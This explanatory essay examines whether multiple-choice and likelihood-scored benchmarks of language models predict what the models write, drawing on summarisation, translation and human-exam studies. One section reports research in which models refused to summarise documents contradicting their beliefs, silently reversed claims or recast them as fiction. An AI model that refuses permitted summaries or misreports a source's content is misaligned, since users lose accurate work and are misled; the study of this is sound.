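# Whether discriminative tests of language models measure their ability to generate the same content

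## Choosing, checking and writing an answer, and what a valid test is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers and companies measure the abilities of such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. On many benchmarks, the model picks an answer from a list instead of writing one, or the tester checks which of several prewritten texts the model gives the highest probability. People often read the score as a measure of what the model can write unaided. Whether they should depends on how choosing an answer relates to writing one, and on what they want to conclude.

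*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) uses a short news item as an example. Mr Ibrahim, a telecoms entrepreneur, launched a $5m prize for elected African leaders who govern well, raise living standards and then leave office. The prize is supposed to be annual, but for the fourth time in five years there is no winner. One summary of the item reads: "The prize from Ibrahim for good governance in Africa has gone unclaimed yet again." Another says that the African Union's executive committee has named the winner. The first summary is faithful, meaning that a reader can infer everything in it from the article alone. The second is unfaithful because a reader can't infer its claim from the article, and it would be unfaithful even if a committee really had named a winner.

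A tester can use this material in three ways. In a choice test, the model gets the article and both summaries and has to pick the faithful one. The wrong option is called a distractor. Because one option must be right, the model only has to notice that the article mentions no winner and reject the summary that does. In checking, the model gets the article and a single summary and has to decide whether that summary is faithful, with no second summary for comparison. In writing, the model gets only the article and has to work out what the news is and state it in a sentence of its own. Random guessing is right half the time in the choice test, and also in checking if the tester uses equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, but it almost never produces a faithful summary in writing.

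Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally distinguish writing, choosing and checking an answer. Q is the question and A is the set of all its correct answers. A model that writes receives only Q and succeeds if its response R is in A. A model that chooses receives Q, one correct answer a and some distractors from outside A, and succeeds only if it returns a. A model that checks receives Q and R and must decide whether R is in A. Choosing therefore only requires separating a from a few wrong texts, which a model might do without being able to find a correct answer by itself.

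### Probabilities, sampling and the scoring of a choice

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "the prize has gone", it might give "to" a probability of 0.5, "unclaimed" 0.2 and "banana" next to nothing. To get the probability of a whole text, the tester feeds the text in, reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next, and multiplies. Long products of small numbers become tiny, so in practice testers add logarithms. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation, which for a prompt x and a text y of m tokens comes to:

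log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The model writes nothing here, since the tester supplies all of y. When a model does write, the program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, has the model compute the next set of probabilities, and repeats until a stopping point. Testers can change how tokens are drawn: greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, a "temperature" setting makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent, and other settings exclude improbable tokens altogether. Biderman and colleagues warn that these settings can change results considerably, so what a model "can write" always depends on them.

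Any two texts are a tiny part of what a model could produce. Suppose a model gives the faithful summary a probability of one in a billion and the unfaithful one, one in ten billion. The faithful summary is then ten times as likely, but in practice the model will write neither.

Likelihood scoring, the oldest way of scoring a choice on today's models, uses this comparison. The tester computes log P for each option and counts the highest as the model's answer. This favours short options, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Testers correct for that by dividing log P by the number of tokens or bytes. They may also subtract the option's log probability without the question, so that common phrases gain no advantage. Tam and colleagues do both in FIB, their benchmark of summary pairs.

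Scores also depend on the wording and style of the options. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that "computer" and "PC" may be equally good answers but split the probability between them, so if only "computer" is on the list, a wrong option can score higher. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that this competition cannot change the model's prediction as long as the total probability of all texts outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on English writing from 1831 to 1930 and found that models trained mainly on recent text can score below random guessing on the longer answers, because they assign a higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic phrasing.

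In another method, the tester gives the model the question with all the options, labelled A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. This is quick, but the model has to match each letter to its answer, and some models fail only at that step. Biderman and colleagues ran GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, on the school science questions of ARC-Easy. It got 72.4% right when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts and 26.5% when they compared letters, about what guessing would get with four options. But Mistral-7B did better with letters on the more difficult ARC-Challenge questions, getting 72.4% right, compared with 50.1% with answer texts.

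The remaining method lets the model reply in words and then extracts its choice, either by searching for a phrase such as "the answer is C" or by having a second model read the reply. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared these automatic readings with human readings of 1,000 replies from eight small models. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and, on the paper's scale, reaches 100 when two readers always agree.

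| What the prompt allowed | Letter probabilities | Phrase search | Best extraction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a fixed format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Free reply | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 |

In one of their examples, a model described a desert and answered that C was probably correct, which it was. A had the highest letter probability, and the phrase search found no answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) adds that where the letter probabilities and the written choice disagree, the written choice is more robust when the tester rewords the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a written, structured choice for this reason. Testers often have no alternative anyway, because many commercial services do not reveal probabilities, and a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, has no meaningful "next letter" after the prompt.

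A model that reasons for a page and ends with "C" has still taken a choice test, because the correct answer was among the options it was given. Even within choice tests, the scoring method matters. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the same exam-style benchmark, MMLU. According to Biderman and colleagues, the programs gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently.

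### Why choice tests became standard

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces multiple-choice testing to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army used the format at scale in 1917, and machine scoring later spread it to schools and driving tests. The format was attractive because grading was cheap and did not depend on the grader.

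Choice tests are also used for language models because one idea has many correct wordings, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. "No leader won the Ibrahim award this year" is as good a summary as the reference one, but a program that compares strings of characters will mark it wrong. A program that counts shared words can also fail, since an unfaithful summary can share many words with a faithful one. Human graders can tell the difference, but they are slow and expensive. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. A choice test avoids the problem by having only one acceptable answer. Mathematics and code partly avoid it too, because a program can often compare two formulas or run the code. Chandak and colleagues argue that recent models have also become good enough to compare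 a freely written answer with a reference answer, a method they call answer matching.

The share of tests that use multiple choice varies between collections. Balepur and colleagues count multiple choice in 32% of the tasks in HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 40% used multiple choice, including 18.5% that used nothing else, and free responses were slightly more common than multiple choice. Users seldom ask a model to choose. Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations call for judging or comparing answers.

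### Validity, and three readings of a score

Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity because they had to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the phenomenon of interest. They divide a benchmark into that phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity.

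Under this definition, a score is valid or invalid only for a particular claim. If a model prefers the faithful summary in 80% of pairs, that score is good evidence of how well it chooses between summaries, which is a useful ability when one model has to rank another's drafts. Using the score as evidence of how well the model writes faithful summaries requires a further argument, and that argument depends on the claim.

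Someone may read the score as a level, meaning that the model would get about 80% right if it wrote the answers itself. They may also read it as a ranking, so that a model with 80% writes better than a model with 70%, whatever either would score in writing. Or they may read it item by item, and conclude that since the model picked the right summary of the Ibrahim story, it could have written one. One of these readings can be right when another is wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on one day's questions both with and without options, which gave 850 pairs of results. Every model did worse without the options, by 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 22% for the weakest, GPT-4o-mini. The order of the six stayed the same whichever of three graders marked the free answers. On that evidence, the choice scores were valid for ranking but too high as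 levels, and they made the weak models look closer to the strong ones than they were.

Six models and one day of news cannot show that rankings generally stay the same when the test format changes, and in a study by Underwood and colleagues they did not. The study compared models by likelihood scoring and then by what they wrote. One model, Talkie-1930, was trained only on text written before 1930. When the task was to fill a gap in a period text, its instruction-tuned version (one with extra training in following requests) chose the authentic wording in 37.4% of cases, against 10.8% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. When the models had to write the missing words themselves, Talkie scored 6.3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen scored 19.1. The likelihood scores were useful as a measure of how well a model had learned the habits of period prose, but they ranked the weaker writer higher.

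### Two inferences from choosing to writing

The item-by-item reading relies on two separate inferences. The first is that a model that chose the correct answer can also write it. Balepur and colleagues mention this as the usual defence of multiple choice and reject it because what models accept and what they produce are often inconsistent. The second is that a model that chose wrongly cannot write the correct answer. People rarely state this inference, but they rely on it whenever they take a low score as proof that an ability is missing.

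Each inference fails on its own kind of item. A recognition-only item is a question that a model gets right as a choice test and wrong when it must write the answer. A production-only item is one that it answers correctly in its own words and gets wrong as a choice test. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the two kinds also settle how far apart the overall scores are:

choice accuracy − writing accuracy = share of recognition-only items − share of production-only items

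Overall scores can therefore match exactly even when the two formats give different results on a quarter of the items, as long as those differences cancel out. Underwood and colleagues argue that multiple choice can replace writing only if recognising a correct answer is about as hard as producing one. Equal difficulty on average would make the overall scores similar, but it would not justify a conclusion about any particular question.

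*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand long recordings, has its main set of questions both as a choice between answers and as a request for a written answer. For five commercial models, 21% of the pairs of model and question were right in both forms and 15% were wrong in both. Another 19% were right only when the model chose an answer (recognition-only), and 6% only when it wrote one (production-only). The remaining 39% or so had partly correct written answers. Leaving those aside, when a model chose correctly, it also wrote a correct answer only a little more than half the time (21 of 40 percentage points). When it chose wrongly, it still wrote a correct answer nearly three times in ten (6 of 21 points).

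Luck explains some of the recognition-only items, but not most of them. Clear failures in writing make up 34% of all pairs. Blind guessing among four options, the number in the published examples, would have given correct choices for a quarter of those, or about 8.5% of all pairs, but the actual figure was 19%. Strict grading also explains some of the items, because when a question asks for a time, the written answer must fall within five seconds of the right one.

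One recognition-only item shows how wide the gap can be. The question was when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten minutes. Given four options, all five models chose the correct time, 08:12. Without the options, they answered 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28, although two quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial. 08:12 was not the closest option to any of these five times, so the models had not simply rounded a rough estimate to the nearest option.

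On a production-only item from the same benchmark, which asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words. All five then failed to pick it from a list, and four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option. A tempting wrong option can hide an ability the model has, and so can the answer format. GPT-NeoX-20B seemed to be guessing on school science questions when it had to answer with a letter. Biderman and colleagues note that if letters had been the standard format when researchers built the model, they might well have concluded that its training data was worthless.

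## Preferring the correct summary and writing a correct summary

The two summaries of the Ibrahim story come from the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB), which Tam and colleagues built to measure how faithful language models are to a news article. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, failed that item because it gave the higher score to the summary in which the African Union names a winner. The model being tested never writes a summary. FIB has 3,581 pairs like this one, and a model "prefers" the faithful summary, and earns a point, if it scores that summary above the unfaithful one. Tam and colleagues treat a model's accuracy on these pairs as a proxy for its factual consistency.

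The articles come from two collections: XSum, which has BBC news with very short summaries, and CNN/DM, which has CNN and Daily Mail stories with summaries of several sentences. To make the faithful summaries, Tam and colleagues took summaries written by people and cut whatever the article did not support. About 90% of the XSum summaries needed cuts, usually because they contained true details that were not in the article. In one, a five-year-old girl had been found with her dead father in a crashed car, and the edited version kept only that a girl had been found in a crashed car. The unfaithful summaries came from older summarising programs. Seven models that write in their own words produced 3,124 of them for 500 XSum articles, and fifteen programs that copy sentences from the article produced 457 for CNN/DM. The researchers then scored 23 language models on pairs of faithful and unfaithful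 summaries.

### What the scoring formula rewards

Raw likelihood favours short texts, and it also favours texts that are probable whatever the article is about. Suppose two summaries have the same length. One is a stock phrase about a winner being announced, with a log probability of −30 given the article and −32 without it. The other is a specific sentence about the unclaimed prize, with −35 given the article and −60 without it. Raw likelihood picks the stock phrase. But the article has raised the stock phrase by only 2 and the specific sentence by 25, so the second sentence depends far more on what the article contains. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures that rise. For an article d and a summary s of T tokens, FIB uses the average rise per token:

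score(s) = (1/T) × [ Σ log p(sₜ | d, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) − Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ]

The formula in the FIB paper adds up the token probabilities before taking the logarithm. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's text describes an average over tokens. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, give the usual average, which takes the logarithm of each token's probability before summing. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.0001, the average log probability is −4.7, and it falls to −8.1 if the second token becomes a thousand times less likely. The formula as printed in the FIB paper gives about −0.05 in both cases, so one very improbable name would barely affect the score of a summary.

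Whether BLOOM looks faithful depends on the scoring formula. On the XSum pairs, where guessing would give 50%, it scored the faithful summary higher 72.4% of the time by average PMI, 59.3% by PMI without the correction for length, 48.6% by raw likelihood and 32.1% by likelihood per token. Tam and colleagues chose average PMI because it separated the two kinds of summary best. That choice is reasonable for testing whether the model's probabilities carry any information about faithfulness.

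PMI is a less natural choice for predicting what the model will write. Sampling uses each token's probability given the article and the words so far, without subtracting anything, so the odds that the model writes one summary rather than the other are the ratio of their raw likelihoods. By that measure, BLOOM was more likely to write the unfaithful summary in slightly over half of the pairs. Tam and colleagues cite work in which a program that used PMI while writing invented less, but ordinary sampling does not use PMI. The problem also occurs outside summarization. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) reports that for one GPT model, scoring whole answers, scoring labels and free writing each gave the best results under some conditions.

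### How the distractor changes the score

Tam and colleagues also kept the faithful summaries fixed and replaced the distractors. Two of the replacements came from automatic methods, FactCC and MFMA. FactCC alters a correct summary by swapping a name, date or number or by negating a verb. MFMA hides many of the names in a correct summary and has a small model fill the gaps. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the edited human summary had the higher average PMI under the model. T0's training data included XSum's summaries.

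| The other summary in the pair | BLOOM, XSum | T0, XSum | BLOOM, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, from a summarising model (FIB) | 72.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 |
| Unfaithful, the original human summary | 84.9 | 29.6 | 75.0 |
| Unfaithful, altered by FactCC | 75.1 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Unfaithful, gaps filled by MFMA | 88.1 | 83.9 | 99.0 |
| Faithful, from a summarising model | 46.2 | 34.9 | 10.8 |

T0 looks much more faithful than BLOOM with FactCC's distractors, but much less faithful with distractors from summarising models. T0 did worst against the original human summaries, which contain the kind of unsupported detail it was trained to imitate. A tester who used only one row of the table could therefore rank either model higher, depending on the row.

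The score in the last column barely measures faithfulness. On CNN/DM, where the distractors are sentences copied word for word from the article, BLOOM preferred the faithful summary in 9.2% of pairs according to the full results (9.6% in the paper's text). Copied sentences can still mislead. One article reported that a Californian regulator had fined the energy company PG&E, and an extracted summary put a sentence from the regulator directly before the PG&E chief executive's quotation "we have worked hard to do the right thing", so that "we" seems to be the regulator. But even when the copied sentences were faithful, BLOOM preferred the human summary only 10.8% of the time, so it was favouring copied text whether or not it was faithful.

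Asking a model in words which summary is better does not necessarily remove this bias. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) showed ChatGPT 373 pairs of summaries, each with a sentence from the article, and asked which summary was more consistent with that sentence. They also had ChatGPT check single summaries. They observed that it tended to accept summaries that shared many words with the article, whether or not the article supported them. Prompts of this kind have largely replaced probabilities for testing commercial chat models. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well models understand grammatical constructions, computes probabilities for open models but has to ask GPT-5 which of two sentences is more likely, with the order shuffled.

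In another FIB experiment, which comes closer to testing writing, Tam and colleagues had each of the seven models that wrote the XSum distractors score all of those distractors, including its own. By average PMI, five of the seven did worst on their own mistakes. BART-large, for example, preferred the faithful summary to T5-large's unfaithful ones 94.2% of the time, but to its own only 24.4% of the time. By likelihood per token, no model preferred the faithful summary to its own mistakes in more than 0.4% of pairs. This is expected, because the models wrote by taking the most probable token at each step and so gave their own mistakes a high probability. A low score on other models' mistakes may mean little for a model's own writing, but a low score on its own mistakes matters because those are the ones a user would read.

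Tam and colleagues did not compare the 23 tested models' FIB accuracy with the faithfulness of the summaries those models write, which would have directly tested whether FIB accuracy is a proxy for faithful writing. Their data do include summaries of 500 articles by each of the seven older models, and 3,124 of these 3,500 summaries (89%) went into the benchmark as unfaithful. The standard for faithfulness was strict, and about the same share of the human summaries failed it.

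### Two texts among all possible texts

A toy case shows why we can't assume that a model that prefers the correct summary would also write a correct one. Suppose a model reads the Ibrahim article and gives the good summary a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the bad one 10⁻³². These values are ordinary for 20-token summaries, where they correspond to average token probabilities of 3.2% and 2.5%. The model prefers the good summary by 100 to 1, which would be a clear success in FIB. But both probabilities are so small that, in practice, the model always writes some other text.

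A model's preference between the two summaries does not determine whether the other texts it could write are faithful. The probability that it writes a faithful summary is the sum of its probabilities for all faithful texts. The pair gives only one term of that sum, 10⁻³⁰, and the probability of one unfaithful text, 10⁻³², so the sum can lie anywhere between almost 0 and almost 1. Two models could both prefer the good summary by exactly 100 to 1, yet one could be faithful 95% of the time, usually writing sentences such as "Nobody won the Ibrahim prize this year", while the other is faithful 5% of the time because it usually names a winner. A third model could have the two probabilities reversed, and so fail the item, but still write faithfully 95% of the time.

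Even a few thousand test pairs would cover a negligible share of what a model could write, so the case for preference tests has to rest on the assumption that whatever makes the correct summary more probable than the incorrect one also affects the summaries the model does write. This is often plausible, because a model that has detected that an article mentions no winner should assign a lower probability to every sentence that names one. But the assumption fails if the difference in probability has another cause, such as copying, or if the pair puts the model in a context that never arises when it writes.

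If two summaries both start with "The prize has gone", the probabilities of those four words cancel, and the comparison depends only on what follows, such as "unclaimed" or "to". The comparison shows which continuation the model is more likely to write after those words, but the result applies to the model's own summaries only if it would begin one that way.

### When pairs predict what a model writes

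Researchers use this idea in minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Tests built from such pairs, or from a correct text and a slightly altered copy, are also called contrastive tests. They are the standard way to examine a model's grammar, and *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) works out when the comparison is fair. It treats the probability of a correct sentence as the probability that people express its message, P(m), times the probability that they do so without an error. If ε is the probability of an error and K is the number of errors someone could make at that point, the correct sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and the version with one particular error has a probability of about ε × (1 − ε) × P(m) / K. Dividing the first by the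 second gives K/ε, which doesn't depend on P(m), so the comparison concerns only grammar.

If the two sentences express different messages, P(m) does not cancel out, and it can outweigh the effect of grammar. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about "he" far more often than about Cordelia, so a model may reasonably give the second sentence the higher probability. Hu and colleagues show the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model. It gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Scoring requires care even when pairs are well matched, and *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of Romanian minimal pairs, notes that adjusting for length and word frequency can change the results.

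This is a serious difficulty for pairs of summaries because a faithful summary and an unfaithful one make different claims by definition, so the comparison always depends partly on how plausible each claim is in general. PMI is meant to correct for this by subtracting each summary's probability without the article, but the correction is only as good as the model's estimate of that general plausibility.

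Even a fair comparison may be a poor measure of what a system writes, and Vamvas and Sennrich tested this directly. They chose faults that are very rare in the output of English–German translation systems, such as replacing a noun with *Ding*, the German for "thing", or using the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative, as people sometimes do when they try to sound correct. They also chose two faults that such systems do have: dropping the negating prefix *un-*, which turns "unexpectedly" into "expectedly", and leaving out a clause. They inserted each fault into correct German translations and recorded how often the system gave the correct version the higher score. They ran the test on full-size systems and on smaller "distilled" ones, which learn from the full-size systems' translations rather than from human ones.

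| Inserted fault | Full-size, human text | Full-size, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| *un-* dropped | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Clause left out | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

With human translations, the distilled systems preferred the wrong genitive in almost 9% of pairs. They hardly ever make this error when they write, so the figure should not be read as a rate of writing errors. Vamvas and Sennrich attribute the difference to the text used in the test. When a system writes, each word follows words it has generated itself, whereas in the test each word follows those of a human translator, whose writing is more varied and noisier. The distilled systems were trained only on machine translations, so human text is especially unfamiliar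 to them. The researchers measured this unfamiliarity as the average gap, in log probability per token, between a system's own best translation and the option it preferred. For the *Ding* pairs, the distilled systems had a gap of 2.5 with human text and 0.7 with machine text.

Vamvas and Sennrich conclude from this that pairs predict behaviour when there is some independent reason to expect the fault and the texts resemble what the system would write. To meet the second condition, they recommend making pairs from machine-written text. They translated the English sentences with four commercial systems, kept the German versions that were correct on the point at issue and inserted the faults into those. Human-written pairs remain useful for testing how well a system handles text that it would not have produced itself.

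Part of the improvement may come from easier items. To check the machine translations with less effort, the researchers kept mostly those that matched the human translation in the relevant words, which shrank the *un-* set from 408 sentences to 180. They acknowledge that this can remove hard cases, but accept it because such cases rarely occur in a system's own writing. By their standard, FIB is a hybrid, since its unfaithful summaries come from models and its faithful ones from people. Who wrote the text greatly affects the scores. On XSum, BLOOM assigned the human summary a higher raw likelihood than an equally faithful machine-written one only 24.5% of the time.

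### Translators that prefer the right pronoun and write the wrong one

Vamvas and Sennrich's pairs made systems look worse than they were. The opposite error appears in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023), which aimed to get translation systems to use earlier sentences. Translation into German requires this because every German noun has a gender. In "The prototype has passed every test, sir. It's working", the word "it" usually becomes *es*, but here it must become *er* because *Prototyp* is masculine. A system that translates the second sentence by itself can't know that *er* is needed.

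The ContraPro test has 12,000 such cases from film subtitles, with *er*, *sie* and *es* correct equally often. The system scores the correct translation and two copies that each have a wrong pronoun, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt turned this into a writing test. The system translates the English passage unaided, and its output counts as correct if it contains the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones. They also tried an intermediate version, in which they gave the system the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and let it continue.

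They compared several systems with the same design, two of which differed only in where their training documents came from. System A learned from whole documents, including both translated documents from the web and genuine German or French documents that a machine had translated into English. System B learned from whole documents only of the second kind, and from isolated sentences from the rest. The names A and B are labels for this table, which gives the percentage correct.

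| Language and test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| German, choosing among translations | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| German, writing freely | 47.8 | 70.5 |
| German, continuing the human translation | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| French, choosing between translations | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| French, writing freely | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| French, continuing the human translation | 74.7 | 75.7 |

The two systems are almost equal on the choice test, but in writing, B leads by almost 23 points in German and 15 in French. The choice scores cover all items, while the writing scores cover only those where the noun is in an earlier sentence, so the first two German rows do not give an exact gap between choosing and writing for either system. A and B can still be compared within each row. The third row covers the same kind of items as the second, so those two rows can also be compared. A produced the right German pronoun 72.2%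 of the time when it was given the human translator's words, and 47.8% of the time when it had to write those words itself.

When the noun was in an earlier sentence, System A wrote *es* correctly in 94.3% of cases, *sie* in 29.9% and *er* in 20.7%. System B's figures were 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8%. System A seems to have defaulted to *es*, the most frequent translation of "it", when writing freely. Its probabilities could be used to rank the right pronoun above the wrong ones, but it often didn't write that pronoun in its translations. Someone choosing between the systems by the choice test alone would have missed this difference.

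The writing test is also flawed, because a translation can be right without containing the expected word, or contain the expected pronoun for the wrong reason. If "it" in "No, it wasn't there" refers to a statue, the German noun *Statue* requires *sie*, but a translator who had chosen a masculine noun would correctly write *er*. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt inspected examples and concluded that large differences in score are real, though small ones mean little. Requiring the expected word probably explains more of the gap in their Russian tests. On items where the translation had to keep a formal or informal way of addressing someone, B scored 95.0% in the choice test and 16.9% in writing.

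Preference and writing scores can also rise together. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained ten English–German systems with 146 million to 977 million parameters. From the smallest system to the largest, the preference score rose from 65.2% to 75.5% and the writing score from 58.4% to 69.4%. The two tests ranked the systems similarly, though not identically. The preference test was therefore a fair guide to writing among systems that differed only in size, but it failed when the systems had learned from different documents. In practice, models from different companies differ in both size and training documents.

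### Faithfulness in the summaries that current models write

Recent studies measure written summaries directly. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about 260 words long, in the style of an institutional research report. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one and contradicts it in the other. The claims cover health, science, social bias, mathematics and other subjects. Models summarised each document, and another model sorted the summaries into eight types. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate warning that the claim was false.

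When documents made claims that the models accept, every model's summaries were faithful close to 100% of the time. On versions that contradicted those claims, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful 66.7% of the time, a drop of 32.3 points and the largest in the study when the prompt simply asked for a summary. A small open model without safety training had the smallest drop, 3.8 points. The material is deliberately difficult, so these figures do not describe ordinary news. Because the two versions are equally hard to understand, the results show that a model can read a document correctly and still not report what it contains.

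The models departed from the documents in different ways. On claims in the safety categories, Claude refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Other summaries weakened "confirmed" to "alleged", or presented the document as satire or fiction. A preference test could have caught the reversals if its author had included them as distractors, but not the refusals, because a model that must compare two summaries has no way to decline to write one. Zahraei and colleagues did not foresee the summaries that treat the document as fiction, and added that type after reading Claude's summaries.

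Writing a summary also depends on conditions that a choice between two fixed summaries leaves out. When the researchers asked Claude to reason before summarising, its faithfulness on the contradicting documents fell to 10.3%. Training had a similar effect on Tulu-3 70B. After its first round of training on example replies, it was faithful on 90.9% of the contradicting documents in the safety categories. The next round, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies, reduced this to 36.3%. Its summaries of the other versions stayed close to perfect, so its reading comprehension had not declined.

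Measuring what models write requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared the labels of several models with those of a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B, on up to 29%. Errors of that size could obscure a difference of a few points between two models, but they are too small to explain a drop from 90.9% to 36.3%. The judge that Zahraei and colleagues used also reached a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement, for the simple division into faithful and unfaithful.

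Models also write unfaithful summaries when there is no conflict of beliefs. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarised clinical trials for different audiences, and an annotator scored 51 of the summaries on a scale from 1 to 3. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, because the summaries often gave numerical results imprecisely or wrongly. A preference test on the same trials would pair a correct figure with an incorrect one chosen by the tester. A model could reject the incorrect figure every time and still write a different wrong number in its own summary.

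## Reasons to expect choice to track writing, and where they fail

Two arguments support treating a model's score on a choice test as evidence of how well it writes. The first is an analogy with human exams, in which students who are good at choosing answers also tend to be good at writing them. The second is that anyone who can write correct answers must be able to tell them from wrong ones, so a model that fails a choice test cannot write correct answers either.

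The argument from exams has three premises:

1. People who score higher on choice tests also score higher when they have to write the answers.
2. The two scores rise together because both depend mostly on the same knowledge and skill.
3. In language models, too, both scores depend mostly on one shared ability.

If all three are true, a tester can rank models' writing ability by their choice scores. Decades of research on exams support the first two, at least in some subjects. The third is an assumption about models, so research on human exams cannot establish it.

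### What exams for people show

The usual evidence is a 2003 meta-analysis by Michael Rodriguez, which averaged earlier studies' correlations between people's scores on multiple-choice and written-answer questions. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they show no such trend. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* (Hift, 2014) reports Rodriguez's averages as 0.92 when both formats used the same stem (the question without its options) and 0.85 when the stems differed. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) describes the same-stem figure as close to 1.

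Those averages are probably corrected for measurement error, because Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, give Rodriguez's uncorrected average as 0.67. An exam samples only a little of what a student knows, and chance errors in both scores pull the correlation down. The standard correction divides by the reliabilities of the two tests, which measure how consistent their scores are:

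corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the observed correlation is 0.67 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, correcting for unreliability gives about 0.90. This corrected figure estimates the correlation between the underlying abilities. A tester who has only one choice score per person and wants to predict the written score has to use the observed 0.67.

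In their own analysis of 98 correlations from 34 studies, Breuer and colleagues again got an uncorrected average of 0.67. The average was 0.80 when people wrote short answers and 0.46 when they wrote essays. It is unclear from their data whether identical stems matter. The correlations average 0.85 in one group and 0.62 in the other, but the labels are probably swapped in either the table or the text. The table has only 12 correlations for different stems, while according to the text about 27 of the 34 studies used different stems.

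How closely multiple-choice scores track written scores also depends on the subject. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* reports corrected correlations between the two for US Advanced Placement exams, which students take at the end of secondary school. The correlations range from 0.77 in English literature to 0.96 in physics. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) reports an experiment with 199 pupils in which the two formats measured the same thing in mathematical reasoning but not in verbal comprehension.

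The second premise, that one ability drives both scores, has support beyond these correlations. Schult and Sparfeldt compared the choice and written questions in two international tests of ten-year-olds, one in reading and one in mathematics. Among German pupils, both formats correlated with school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed by at most 0.02. Hift explains such results with an example question about a 24-year-old woman who has a nosebleed, swollen lymph nodes and very few platelets. The student must pick the most urgent of five treatments, all of which doctors use for similar patients. Hift argues that nobody can recognise the right treatment without first diagnosing her, which a written answer would also require.

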